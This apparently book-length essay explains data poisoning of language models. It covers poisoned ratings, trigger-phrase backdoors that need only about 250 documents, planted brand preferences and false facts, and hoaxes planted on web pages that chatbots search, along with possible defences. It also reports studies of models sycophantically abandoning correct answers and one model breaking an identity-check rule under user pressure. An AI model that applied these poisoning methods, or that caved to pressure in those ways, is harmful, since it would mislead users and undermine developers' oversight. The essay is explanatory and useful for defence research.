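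### Defences against dishonest ratings

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from one account can enter a round of training. The main experiment in *LLM Hypnosis* involved 200 poisoned examples, so with a limit of five per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts. The run that reached 16% on open questions involved 5,000 poisoned examples, which would take 1,000 accounts. Presumably few honest users rate answers often enough for the limit to affect them. A limit is much less useful against a large group, because its members already have separate accounts.

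A developer can also look for ratings that don't fit the rest, as Meta's researchers did with simulated trolls. This check, the researchers' filters, and averages that discount extreme values would probably all fail against a group that supplies most of the ratings on a subject.

Hillel and colleagues' attack has a more specific sign, because the user's message contains the false claim before the model repeats it. A developer could ignore approval of answers that mostly repeat what the user supplied, or ask the model the same question without the supplied text and check whether its answer resembles the approved one. Such a rule would also discard some honest ratings, such as those from people who asked the chatbot to proofread a paragraph. Hillel and colleagues didn't test it, so how well it would work is unknown.

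Filters that look for harmful content seem to be a poor defence. Xia and colleagues ran their poisoned dialogues through two sets of word-based rules and a safety model. The rules removed none of them, and the safety model removed at most 0.6%. A polite suggestion about treatment or a wrong date isn't obviously harmful. Checking who the contributors were, or whether the same two people kept appearing together, might have worked better against this attack, but the researchers didn't test either.

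Defences applied afterwards were only partly successful. Without a defence, one counselling model recommended a named drug in 84% of test conversations that contained the phrase. A filter on the model's answers reduced this to 57%, and extra safety training with a reward model reduced it to 51%. Safety training with DPO left it almost unchanged at 85%. Both kinds of training used general safety data that contained nothing about the planted behaviour.

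The remaining option is to test the new model before release. General ability tests tend to miss planted claims, but a company could compare the old and new models' answers to a long list of factual questions, and add questions on any subject that received an unusual number of ratings. It would have to ask the questions in both open-ended and multiple-choice form, because the two forms gave such different results in Hillel and colleagues' experiments.

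If a test or a complaint reveals a problem, the company can return to the previous model, as OpenAI did. Poison in the pretraining text is harder to undo this way, because every later version of the model may share it. OpenAI noticed the flattery within two days because it appeared in all sorts of conversations, but the wrong date for the Tarnwick bridge would affect only the few people who asked about it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so by the time one of those people complained, the last model without the error might be several versions old.

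## Whether more true and varied text dilutes a falsehood

It is natural to expect the sheer size of the training text to protect a model from liars. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A training corpus contains trillions of words, so any one false claim is a minute part of it.
2. Few people post falsehoods on purpose.
3. Their falsehoods conflict with one another, while true accounts agree.
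4. A model's answers reflect the balance of its training text.
5. Therefore the truth dominates.

The claim about balance is roughly right, as the earlier derivation from the training loss suggests, but the balance that matters is among passages on the same point. The probability of answering 1913 depends on what people wrote about the Tarnwick bridge, and a billion pages about football don't change it. If real models work like that, a vast corpus offers much less protection than its size suggests.

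### Does a bigger corpus take more poison?

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training text. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share meant more poisoned documents, and the largest models seemed the hardest to attack. Souly and colleagues tested this in the study behind the 250-document figure by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead of their share.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The corpora therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each corpus and ran every combination three times.

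The poison was meant to plant a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher for text that is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size.

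Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result changed little even though the share fell more than twentyfold.

The attack worked about equally well when models of the same size were trained on half or twice the usual amount of clean text. This helps rule out the possibility that it withstood the extra dilution in larger models only because larger models learn more from each example.

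Souly and colleagues then varied other conditions, using a different backdoor that made Pythia 6.9B switch from English to German. They resumed its training from halfway through, with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the rate. The timing of the poison, whether a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end, also made no clear difference.

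Poisoned examples were less effective when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. If so, posting on the public web would suit an attacker, because the posts would be thinly spread across batches.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

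Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made it switch more than 80% of the time, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

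They fitted a formula to the Llama results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the total number of training examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. The success rate stays the same if 0.86^k × log n does, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies log n by 5/3, and offsetting that takes log(5/3)/−log(0.86), or about 3.4, more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit about as well, so it would be unwise to apply this one far outside the range they tested.

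The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, mattered far more. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

These experiments are strong evidence that volume alone does not protect a model. But the largest model had only 13 billion weights, and the backdoors relied on a trigger phrase that hardly anybody else uses, so no clean document shows the model what normally follows it. Souly and colleagues did not test false claims that clean documents would contradict, such as a wrong date for a well-known bridge.

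A vast corpus does dilute general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching models with and without randomly poisoned text and compared how well they predicted clean text. The increase in perplexity roughly followed

damage ≈ C × (poison rate)^a

so the share of poison matters here. Halder and colleagues prove that in a smooth, well-behaved model a would normally be 2, and a tenfold cut in the poison rate would reduce the damage a hundredfold. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and over the course of training. In one version of their simplified theory a is always below 1, in which case a tenfold cut reduces the damage less than tenfold. Dilution would still work, only more slowly.

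### Five hundred false passages in three places

A hypothetical example, based on the frequency rule and not on an experiment, may help reconcile these results. Suppose a group plants 500 false passages on each of three subjects. The first is the opening year of the Golden Gate Bridge, which people have correctly given as 1937 in 50,000 passages. The second is the opening year of the Tarnwick bridge, which people have given correctly in 100 passages. The third is a nonsense phrase that nobody else uses.

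| Subject | Competing passages | False share | False share after 10,000 more honest passages on the subject | False share after a billion passages on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 50,000 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Tarnwick bridge | 100 | 83% | 4.7% | 83% |
| Nonsense phrase | 0 | 100% | 4.8% | 100% |

A chatbot that always picks the likeliest answer would get the Golden Gate Bridge right and the Tarnwick bridge wrong. The group would need more than 50,000 passages to reverse the Golden Gate answer, but 101 would have been enough for Tarnwick. For Tarnwick and the nonsense phrase, honest text on the subject makes a large difference, but text on other subjects makes none.

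The last column oversimplifies. All text adjusts the same weights, so training on text about football could disturb what a model has learned about bridges. Text about similar bridges might also lead the model to guess a date in the 1930s.

The table also assumes that the model has learned whatever the text contains. Lies make up 83% of the passages whether there are five against one true passage or 500 against 100, but a model may learn almost nothing from six passages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that even a model trained on error-free text will be wrong about many rare facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, its analysis predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

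The number of false passages seems to largely determine whether the model learns the claim, while their share of the text on that subject seems to determine whether the claim prevails over competing ones. A backdoor has no competing claims, which would explain why Souly and colleagues found that only the number mattered. The ratings experiments also fit this explanation, since ordinary feedback about other subjects did not weaken a planted claim about an invented animal.

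The example also undermines the premise that liars are few. Their effect depends on their share of the passages about a subject, and one person with a language model can write a great many. Honest people seldom write down what nobody disputes. A newly invented rumour may have no text contradicting it until a fact-checker notices it. Such a subject is a data void, one with so little reliable text that a few sources dominate.

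### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues, who traced public comments into training data, also trained models on poisoned text. These runs are a useful check on the example because they planted opinions instead of a backdoor. The aim was to make models favour one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers replaced between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training text with short passages praising the favoured company, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary chat and safety data.

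The test used 20 new statements about each pair of companies. Each statement had two versions with the names swapped, and the researchers recorded which version the model assigned the higher probability. Clean models chose the favoured company a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate.

| Poison rate | 65M weights, before fine-tuning | 65M, after | 1.3B weights, before fine-tuning | 1.3B, after |
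|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the lowest rate, the effect before fine-tuning is nearly four times as large in the larger model. But Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so the same rate gave the larger model 20 times as much poison. Comparing models that received similar amounts is more informative, and two such models shifted by similar amounts. At a rate of 0.01%, the smallest model received about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. A model with 709 million weights received about 284,000 at a rate of 0.001% and shifted by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison each, the two shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

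The amount of poison therefore predicts the shift fairly well, even when the amount of clean text differs elevenfold. The fit isn't perfect. The largest model, with about 520,000 poisoned tokens, shifted by 11.2 points, while one with 150 million weights shifted by 16.0 after seeing slightly more. Still, this is close to what the example predicts for a subject on which little other text takes a clear side. (A clean corpus does mention Citroën and Renault, but probably contains few sentences that declare one of them better on rough roads.)

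Above a certain amount, adding more poison hardly increased its effect. In the largest model, raising the poison rate from 0.01% to 0.1% added only 0.3 points. Each run drew its poison from just 40 short passages, so at the highest rate the model must have trained on every one of them thousands of times. A campaign with more varied text might have a greater effect.

These are small models, and a slight lean towards Boeing is much less than a false belief. Nobody can look up whether Boeing is "better", so the experiment also doesn't show how a planted claim fares against a well-documented fact.

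### False facts with true competitors

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, did plant checkable falsehoods. (A different Zhang wrote the Reddit study.) They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. For one attack, 0.1% of that text consisted of invented dialogues in which an assistant gave biased answers to 50 product comparisons and wrong answers to 50 factual ones, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

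After pretraining and two further stages of training, the poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for facts as well as products. The 7-billion-weight model generated the false claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, along with areas for both. Texas is more than 50% larger than California.

False comparisons may well have outnumbered true ones in the training data, so this result probably doesn't count against dilution by true text, even though Texas is a familiar subject. A tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or about a million tokens for each of the 100 comparisons if the researchers divided the poison evenly. That is enough for thousands of short dialogues about the two states' areas, and an ordinary web sample of 100 billion tokens probably contains far fewer sentences that compare them. Zhang and colleagues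 didn't try the false comparisons at any lower rate, which would have been the most useful test of dilution.

The best-known experiment in which false text competed with plentiful true text concerns medicine. Alber and colleagues, led from New York University, published it in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a public training corpus, using medical misinformation that a language model had written. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false vaccine claims produced 4.8% more harmful content. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate.

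Any broad corpus contains a lot of accurate writing about vaccines, so this result is evidence that true text doesn't cancel a falsehood completely. This fits the frequency rule. In the worked example, 50,000 true passages reduced the false answer to about 1%, and a model that samples unlikely answers will still sometimes give it. An increase of 4.8% seems modest beside the headline that a thousandth of a percent can corrupt a model. But the study measured harmful content in general, and a model could have become much more wrong about one vaccine than that average implies.

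The study didn't identify the smallest amount of misinformation that would have had an effect, according to the journalist John Timmer, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup*. TechSpot also concluded that medical misinformation already on the web may have affected existing models, even without an attacker.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. The researchers had more success comparing a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. This method works for subjects that have such a database, but there isn't one for small bridges.

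Krestnikov's experiments with mathematical problems test the effect of relative frequency most directly, because the training text contained both true and false solutions to the same kinds of problem. When a single false rule produced 60% of the solutions, his models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, they preferred it in 90%. The models were tiny, but the effect is in the direction the worked example predicts.

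### Scattered errors and coordinated ones

Many honest mistakes do conflict with one another, and this helps the truth because the errors are spread across different wrong answers, as in the earlier example of the 20 wrong opening years. Krestnikov trained very small models on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, and varied how many different false rules produced the errors. The correct solution beat a false one in 47% of comparisons with one false rule, 79% with two, and 90% with ten.

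The correct solution's share of the total probability didn't rise (47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two), so the gain came from the split.

For a person using a chatbot, it may be enough that the correct answer is more likely than any single error. When Krestnikov had somewhat larger models write out their most likely solution, those trained on scattered errors got 52.8% of problems right, compared with 35.5% for those trained on one consistent false rule. In models of that size, correct solutions also had a small advantage beyond the effect of errors being divided among many alternatives. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one kept 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

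A coordinated group avoids the split by agreeing on one wrong date. Krestnikov tested this case in ordinary prose too. He altered Wikipedia paragraphs by one fixed scheme, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and mixed them in equal parts with the originals. The models showed no preference for the true versions.

A group can also vary everything in its posts except the date, and each post will still count as a vote for that date. By the same reasoning, varied true text helps only if it concerns the disputed point.

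*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) casts some doubt on whether broad training gives a model a general sense of what is true, which it could apply to a claim it has seen only in a few suspicious posts. The researchers showed models a few obvious truths and falsehoods, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested the models on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that judged claims by how plausible they sounded would do badly. As pretraining went on, the models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility, with no steady improvement. Even a model with good general judgement would have little basis for rejecting a wrong date for a bridge, because the wrong date sounds as plausible as the right one.

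### What later training removes

Text that comes after the poison can weaken its effect, and here too relevance seems to matter. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo models to switch to German, then trained them further on examples of German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and with at least 100 it worked less than 30% of the time. Similar training removed the backdoor almost entirely from the poisoned Pythia model. Tens of thousands of unrelated examples mixed in with the poison earlier had made little difference.

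Unrelated text did weaken the backdoors when it came after the poison. In Pythia, the language switch faded slowly over more than 1,700 steps of clean training. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. The timing may matter because poison spread throughout training keeps reinforcing the backdoor. A false claim on the public web would mostly be spread throughout pretraining, but fine-tuning comes after pretraining.

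Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models on helpful and safe dialogues and then applied preference tuning. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards: producing gibberish, leaking the user's prompt and asserting the planted comparisons. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the training text was poisoned. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed. Safety training teaches a model to refuse such requests, but it probably included nothing about the size of Texas.

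The planted brand preferences don't fit this explanation so well. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in Graf and colleagues' larger models, although the chat and safety data were not chosen to counter it. At the highest poison rate, the model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The largest model kept 2 to 3 points of its shift when the poison was labelled as a user-assistant exchange or a question and answer, but none when it had no such labels, as in an ordinary comment.

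The fine-tuned models may have learned to distinguish chats from comment pages. If so, the preference might still have been there but no longer affected their answers. Graf and colleagues didn't test this. It is also unclear why false comparisons lasted in one study while brand preferences mostly faded in the other, since the models, the fine-tuning data and the planted claims all differed.

Ordinary fine-tuning might make the model less likely to give the false date for the Tarnwick bridge, but a developer couldn't count on it. A modest number of examples with the right date would probably help more than any amount of general chat, though someone at the company would first have to know the date was wrong.

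## How a model's credulity compares with a person's

People also learn most of what they believe from others, and some of it is false. Hardly anyone who knows that the Tarnwick bridge opened in 1931 was there to see it. So it would be unfair to compare a model with an imaginary person who checks everything.

The comparison also has to distinguish training from conversation. Most experiments that borrow their designs from psychology test models in conversation, so they provide little evidence about how a forum post affects a model during pretraining.

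### Does understanding a claim begin with believing it?

Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a second step. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) tested the two views in what looked like a study of language learning. Participants read statements about Hopi words, such as "A tica is a fox", and then saw the word "true" or "false". On some trials, the researchers interrupted them as they took this in. The interruptions made people more likely to remember false statements as true, but did not make them worse at remembering that true statements were true. Spinoza's view predicts this, because an interruption would prevent only the second step.

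In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) gave people false information about a criminal defendant or a student. Participants who were distracted or hurried tended to believe it, and they used it when sentencing the defendant or rating how much they liked the student.

Later work found limits to the effect. Hasson and colleagues (2005), in a paper also titled *Believe It or Not*, found that interruptions did not make people worse at remembering that a statement was false if its falsity was informative. Learning that "Amy is liberal" is false suggests that Amy is conservative, whereas learning that a tica is not a fox leaves a person with almost nothing to remember. People also quickly reject claims such as "soft soap is edible", even when distracted, according to the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* The article describes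 another objection, from the psychologists Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder, that people who have forgotten whether a statement was true may guess that it was. Studies that separate memory from guessing have supported Descartes's view.

In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse. When the claims were implausible, people more often mistook true ones for false. Brain imaging still gives Spinoza's view some support. *Evidence for Spinozan "Unbelieving" in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex* reports extra activity in that region when people think about something without believing it, which suggests that disbelief takes effort. On balance, understanding a claim probably doesn't force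 anyone to believe it, but people tend to accept plausible claims, such as a wrong opening date for a small bridge, when they have no chance to think.

Some psychologists think models are much more credulous than this. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that training on text amounts to treating it as true, because all training text changes the weights and no separate process checks where it came from. They compare this to people's bias towards believing what they hear.

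Models train on a great deal of text about Hogwarts, but that text usually contains signs that it is fiction, and models can normally say so. Planted falsehoods lack such signs, and in experiments with documents labelled false, even explicit warnings did little to stop models from believing the claims. People similarly often keep using information after being told it is wrong.

### Repeating a claim

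Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in 1977. College students rated the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in every session. The students rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, whether or not the statements were true. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

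Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) checked what each participant knew and found that repetition raised truth ratings even for claims the participant knew to be false. Their paper, *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, contradicted psychologists' long-held assumption that knowledge protects people from the effect, so that repetition could not convince anyone that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Fazio's team later found similar effects in five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020). A higher rating falls short of belief, though, and someone who rates a claim as slightly more likely after hearing it twice may never act on it.

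Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, looked for the effect in four small models within a single conversation. They instructed each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Across 336,000 ratings (some of them for importance, interest and sentiment instead of truth), repetition had these average effects:

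| Model | Change in truth rating | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Only Gemma showed a large effect that was strongest for truth. Qwen gave repeated statements higher ratings for everything, which looks more like a general response to familiarity. The researchers also fitted a line to the average ratings:

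rating when repeated = rating when new + offset + (rating when new − 4) × tilt

At the higher of two randomness settings, Gemma's offset was 0.868 and its tilt was −0.365. With these values, the rating of a statement the model would otherwise have rated 2 rises by 1.6 points, while the rating of one it would have rated 6 rises by about 0.1. Repetition therefore raised ratings most for the statements Gemma rated least true. But the models were playing social media users, so they may have been partly imitating human credulity.

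Arguments may influence models more than repetition does. Bouleimen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues in which GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion.

The frequency of a claim matters much more in training than in a feed, and ten posts by one person can count as much as ten posts by ten people. Repetition in a feed did not affect GPT-5-nano, but that is no evidence that the model would not have learned a claim repeated across the web in its training data.

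### Going along with a majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a reference line. The answer was easy to see, but the other people in the room were actors, who on most trials gave the same wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that participants made errors 2.8% of the time against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, and that larger majorities had little further effect. Against three opponents, some participants made one error in 12 trials and others made 12. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a study of conformity in models, notes that in Asch's work a dissenting voice in the group reduced the pressure to conform.

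In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) adapted Asch's experiment for six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked each model 100 times to fill in the missing word in a sentence, to find out which words it preferred. The model then chose between words, first on its own and then after reading that other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

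The model chose a word it often wrote anyway 22 percentage points more often after one other participant had picked it, and 49 points more often after ten had. For words the model had never written, the increase with ten others was 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 if it was somewhat further away and zero if its meaning was very different. Increasing the group from five to ten made little difference.

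These figures aren't directly comparable with Asch's 33%, because his participants gave visibly wrong answers, while the models mostly switched between words that both suited the sentence. The models changed their answers when the question was fairly open, but hardly ever when the group's answer clashed with their own. A person might well do the same, often sensibly, because other people's choices are some evidence about which word is best. The results suggest that a unanimous group would sway a model more easily on an obscure date than on a famous one, although the test used only ten sentences.

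### Vigilance about sources and motives

In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues offered a less gloomy account of human belief, arguing that people have "epistemic vigilance", a set of abilities for avoiding being misinformed. People use some of these abilities to judge the source, such as whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and others to judge the content, mainly by whether it fits with what they already know. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, has since argued at length that people are much less gullible than many psychologists assume. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of vigilance in AI agents, cites evidence that people weigh advice roughly as an ideal reasoner would after taking the adviser's motives into account.

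Participants in Gilbert's and Hasher's experiments had little reason to be vigilant. Nobody has a motive to lie about the Hopi word for fox, and participants lost nothing by being wrong. However, people are poor at recognising lies. According to the research summarised in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), they assume by default that others are truthful and become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an inconsistency or a warning. Police officers do little better than anyone else, though structured methods of interviewing and analysis can raise accuracy to around 70%. Vigilance therefore probably protects people better against a source they have reason to distrust than against a polite stranger who makes a plausible claim.

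Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested seven models for vigilance. A simulated user disputed the model's answer to a multiple-choice, science or mathematics question, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Counting only how often a model gives way would reward plain stubbornness, so the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

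c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of conversations with a user who is right in which the model gives way, and F is the same share for users who are wrong. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means the model better distinguishes good corrections from bad ones. A negative c means it tends to give way whether or not the user is right.

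Suppose one model defers to 80% of users who are right and 20% of those who are wrong. Its sensitivity (d′) is 1.68 and its response bias (c) is 0. A second model defers to 95% and 80%, which gives a d′ of 0.80 and a c of −1.24. The second model accepts more good corrections but is much worse at telling them from bad ones.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro did best, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8. They abandoned correct answers in at most 25% of conversations in which the user was wrong. The three Ministral models did so in 53% to 81%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55% to 97% and Llama 3.3 70B, by then an old model, in 96% to 100%, depending on the kind of pressure. Forceful wording added little. Citing a textbook the model couldn't consult had more effect, making five models more likely to give way and four worse at telling good corrections from bad. The textbooks were invented when the user was wrong and real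 when the user was right, so a model that recognized real titles could have used them to tell right users from wrong ones.

Instructing models to change their answers only on good evidence mostly made them less likely to change answers, whether or not the user was right. When a user claimed authority, the instruction cut how often Llama accepted wrong users' claims from 97% to 11%, but also cut how often it accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. No people took the test, so the results can't show whether GPT-6 Luna is more or less vigilant than a typical person.

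### Comparing people and models faculty by faculty

Models are worst placed during training. When they answer, they have rough equivalents of several human safeguards, and sometimes good ones.

A person who remembers hearing a wrong date from a neighbour may discount it after learning that the neighbour makes things up. Pretraining keeps no separate record of who said what, although a model can learn to give less weight to a kind of source that its training text has repeatedly shown to be wrong. In a conversation, the source is still in the model's context. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the instructions of an unmodified Qwen3-8B, the model sometimes went along with it, but its answers almost always identified where the fact came from. Models trained on documents about the same fact mostly presented it as their own knowledge.

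Sutradhar and Roger also translated the models' internal activity into words and measured how strongly terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These terms appeared strongly when the unmodified model processed answers that relied on the false fact, but weakly in models trained on that fact. Slocum and colleagues found conflicting evidence, since their ordinary probes classified many claims as true even when the model had received them only in its instructions.

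People also judge motives, including whether a speaker is selfish and has an incentive to deceive, as *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes. Pretraining doesn't require a model to consider why somebody wrote a sentence before learning from it. A model can consider motives when it answers, but its suspicion is inconsistent. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), models judging whether texts were deceptive leaned towards "truthful" when the prompt was simple. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some small models lean towards "deceptive" instead. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3 called more messages truthful after receiving material on the theory that people assume honesty by default. Material on a theory that liars avoid checkable details made the models more suspicious in four of five collections of messages. People are also bad at spotting a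 liar from words alone, so models may be no worse at it.

A person can check the date of a bridge by walking to it and reading the plaque, but a model in pretraining has only its text. A chatbot with a search tool can look for evidence when it answers, but it mostly finds more text by strangers, which may include planted comments.

Models can resist pressure from users when they have a clear check to rely on, though questions about old bridges seldom come with one. In their second experiment, Basta and colleagues had models act as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never made the change without valid confirmation, however hard the user pressed. One of the five was Llama, which had given up nearly every correct answer in the first experiment. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58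 of 672 conversations, mostly after the user claimed authority.

Checking for consistency is harder for both people and models. A resident might realize that the bridge can't date from 1913 because her grandfather helped build it in 1930. Pretraining has no step that compares contradictory passages to determine which is right. A model can make that comparison when it answers, although longer reasoning seldom overturned the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted. Knowing the correct answer didn't reliably help Fazio's participants either.

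People can choose what to read and abandon a website that has misled them, although many prefer sources that agree with them. A model in training learns from whatever text remains after the developer curates the data. A model with a search tool has some choice over what to search for and which of the highly ranked pages to read.

People and models also face different consequences for being wrong. Someone who gives the wrong date in a public talk may be embarrassed and take more care next time. In pretraining, the only penalty is the loss, which doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Preference tuning penalises answers that raters dislike, which helps with the date of the Tarnwick bridge only if the raters know it. After release, a wrong answer brings no such penalty unless the company uses it in later training.

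### One deceived person and one deceived model

A person who believes the wrong date might tell a few friends, but a chatbot can repeat it to everyone who asks. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had asked about the Tarnwick bridge each week, 500 people would have asked per week, or 26,000 in a year. Even if the model gave the false date only 5% of the time, it would have misled about 1,300 of them.

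A misled model would also repeat the same error across its conversations. When some residents of a town get a date wrong, neighbours who remember the right one can correct them. A thousand conversations with the same model provide no such independent check, though two users who compare answers may mistake their agreement for confirmation. This makes one model a far more attractive target for an attacker than one person.

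But a company can correct a model for all its users at once, while nobody can do the same for a town of people who believe something false. OpenAI corrected ChatGPT's flattery within days, and a standing instruction could correct the bridge's date within hours, at least in answers to direct questions. Retraining might be less thorough than it looks, as it was in the experiment with false capitals.

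Central correction also depends on someone noticing the error and reporting it to the company. A resident whose grandfather built the bridge may hear the wrong date in conversation and object. But she already knows when the bridge opened, so she is unlikely to ask a chatbot and discover its error.

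## Falsehoods planted on pages that chatbots search

A chatbot that searches the web can give the false date for the Tarnwick bridge without having trained on that date. In retrieval poisoning, the false date only has to be on a page that the search returns.

### From a question to a cited page

The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a snippet of perhaps 25 words. The system passes the question to the model along with the snippets or longer extracts from the pages, and the model writes an answer with links to some of those pages.

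The search engine DuckDuckGo uses a short version of this procedure for Search Assist, the AI-generated answers that it often shows above its results. According to its help pages, the feature scans the web for relevant content and generates a brief answer with links to one or two sources. In the company's podcast *Duck Tales* (2026), its founder said that DuckDuckGo crawls those pages "in real time" and argued that short answers leave less room for mistakes. That may be true of the model's own mistakes, but an answer based on only one or two pages draws on little that could contradict a false claim in one of them.

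Other search engines show similar summaries. In the test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google showed them for all but three queries and Bing for fewer than half.

How soon planted text takes effect, or a correction removes it, depends on when the search engine next copies the page, which for a busy site could be within hours. As Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out, search indexes lag behind the live web and may drop older pages altogether. But old text can also surface. The same study recalls that Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. (That wasn't poisoning, since the joker can hardly have been trying to fool a chatbot that didn't exist yet.)

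### The rabies hoax of June 2026

The Reddit community r/poisonai began in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. Unlike Poison Fountain, which serves machine-made errors to crawlers, it relies on members who post invented news themselves. One post announced that American regulators had classified vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup. The most popular story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. Futurism found dozens of posts mourning him. Members kept up the pretence in the replies, and some scolded AI models for describing Vance as alive. Those complaints suggest that at least some chatbots were answering correctly.

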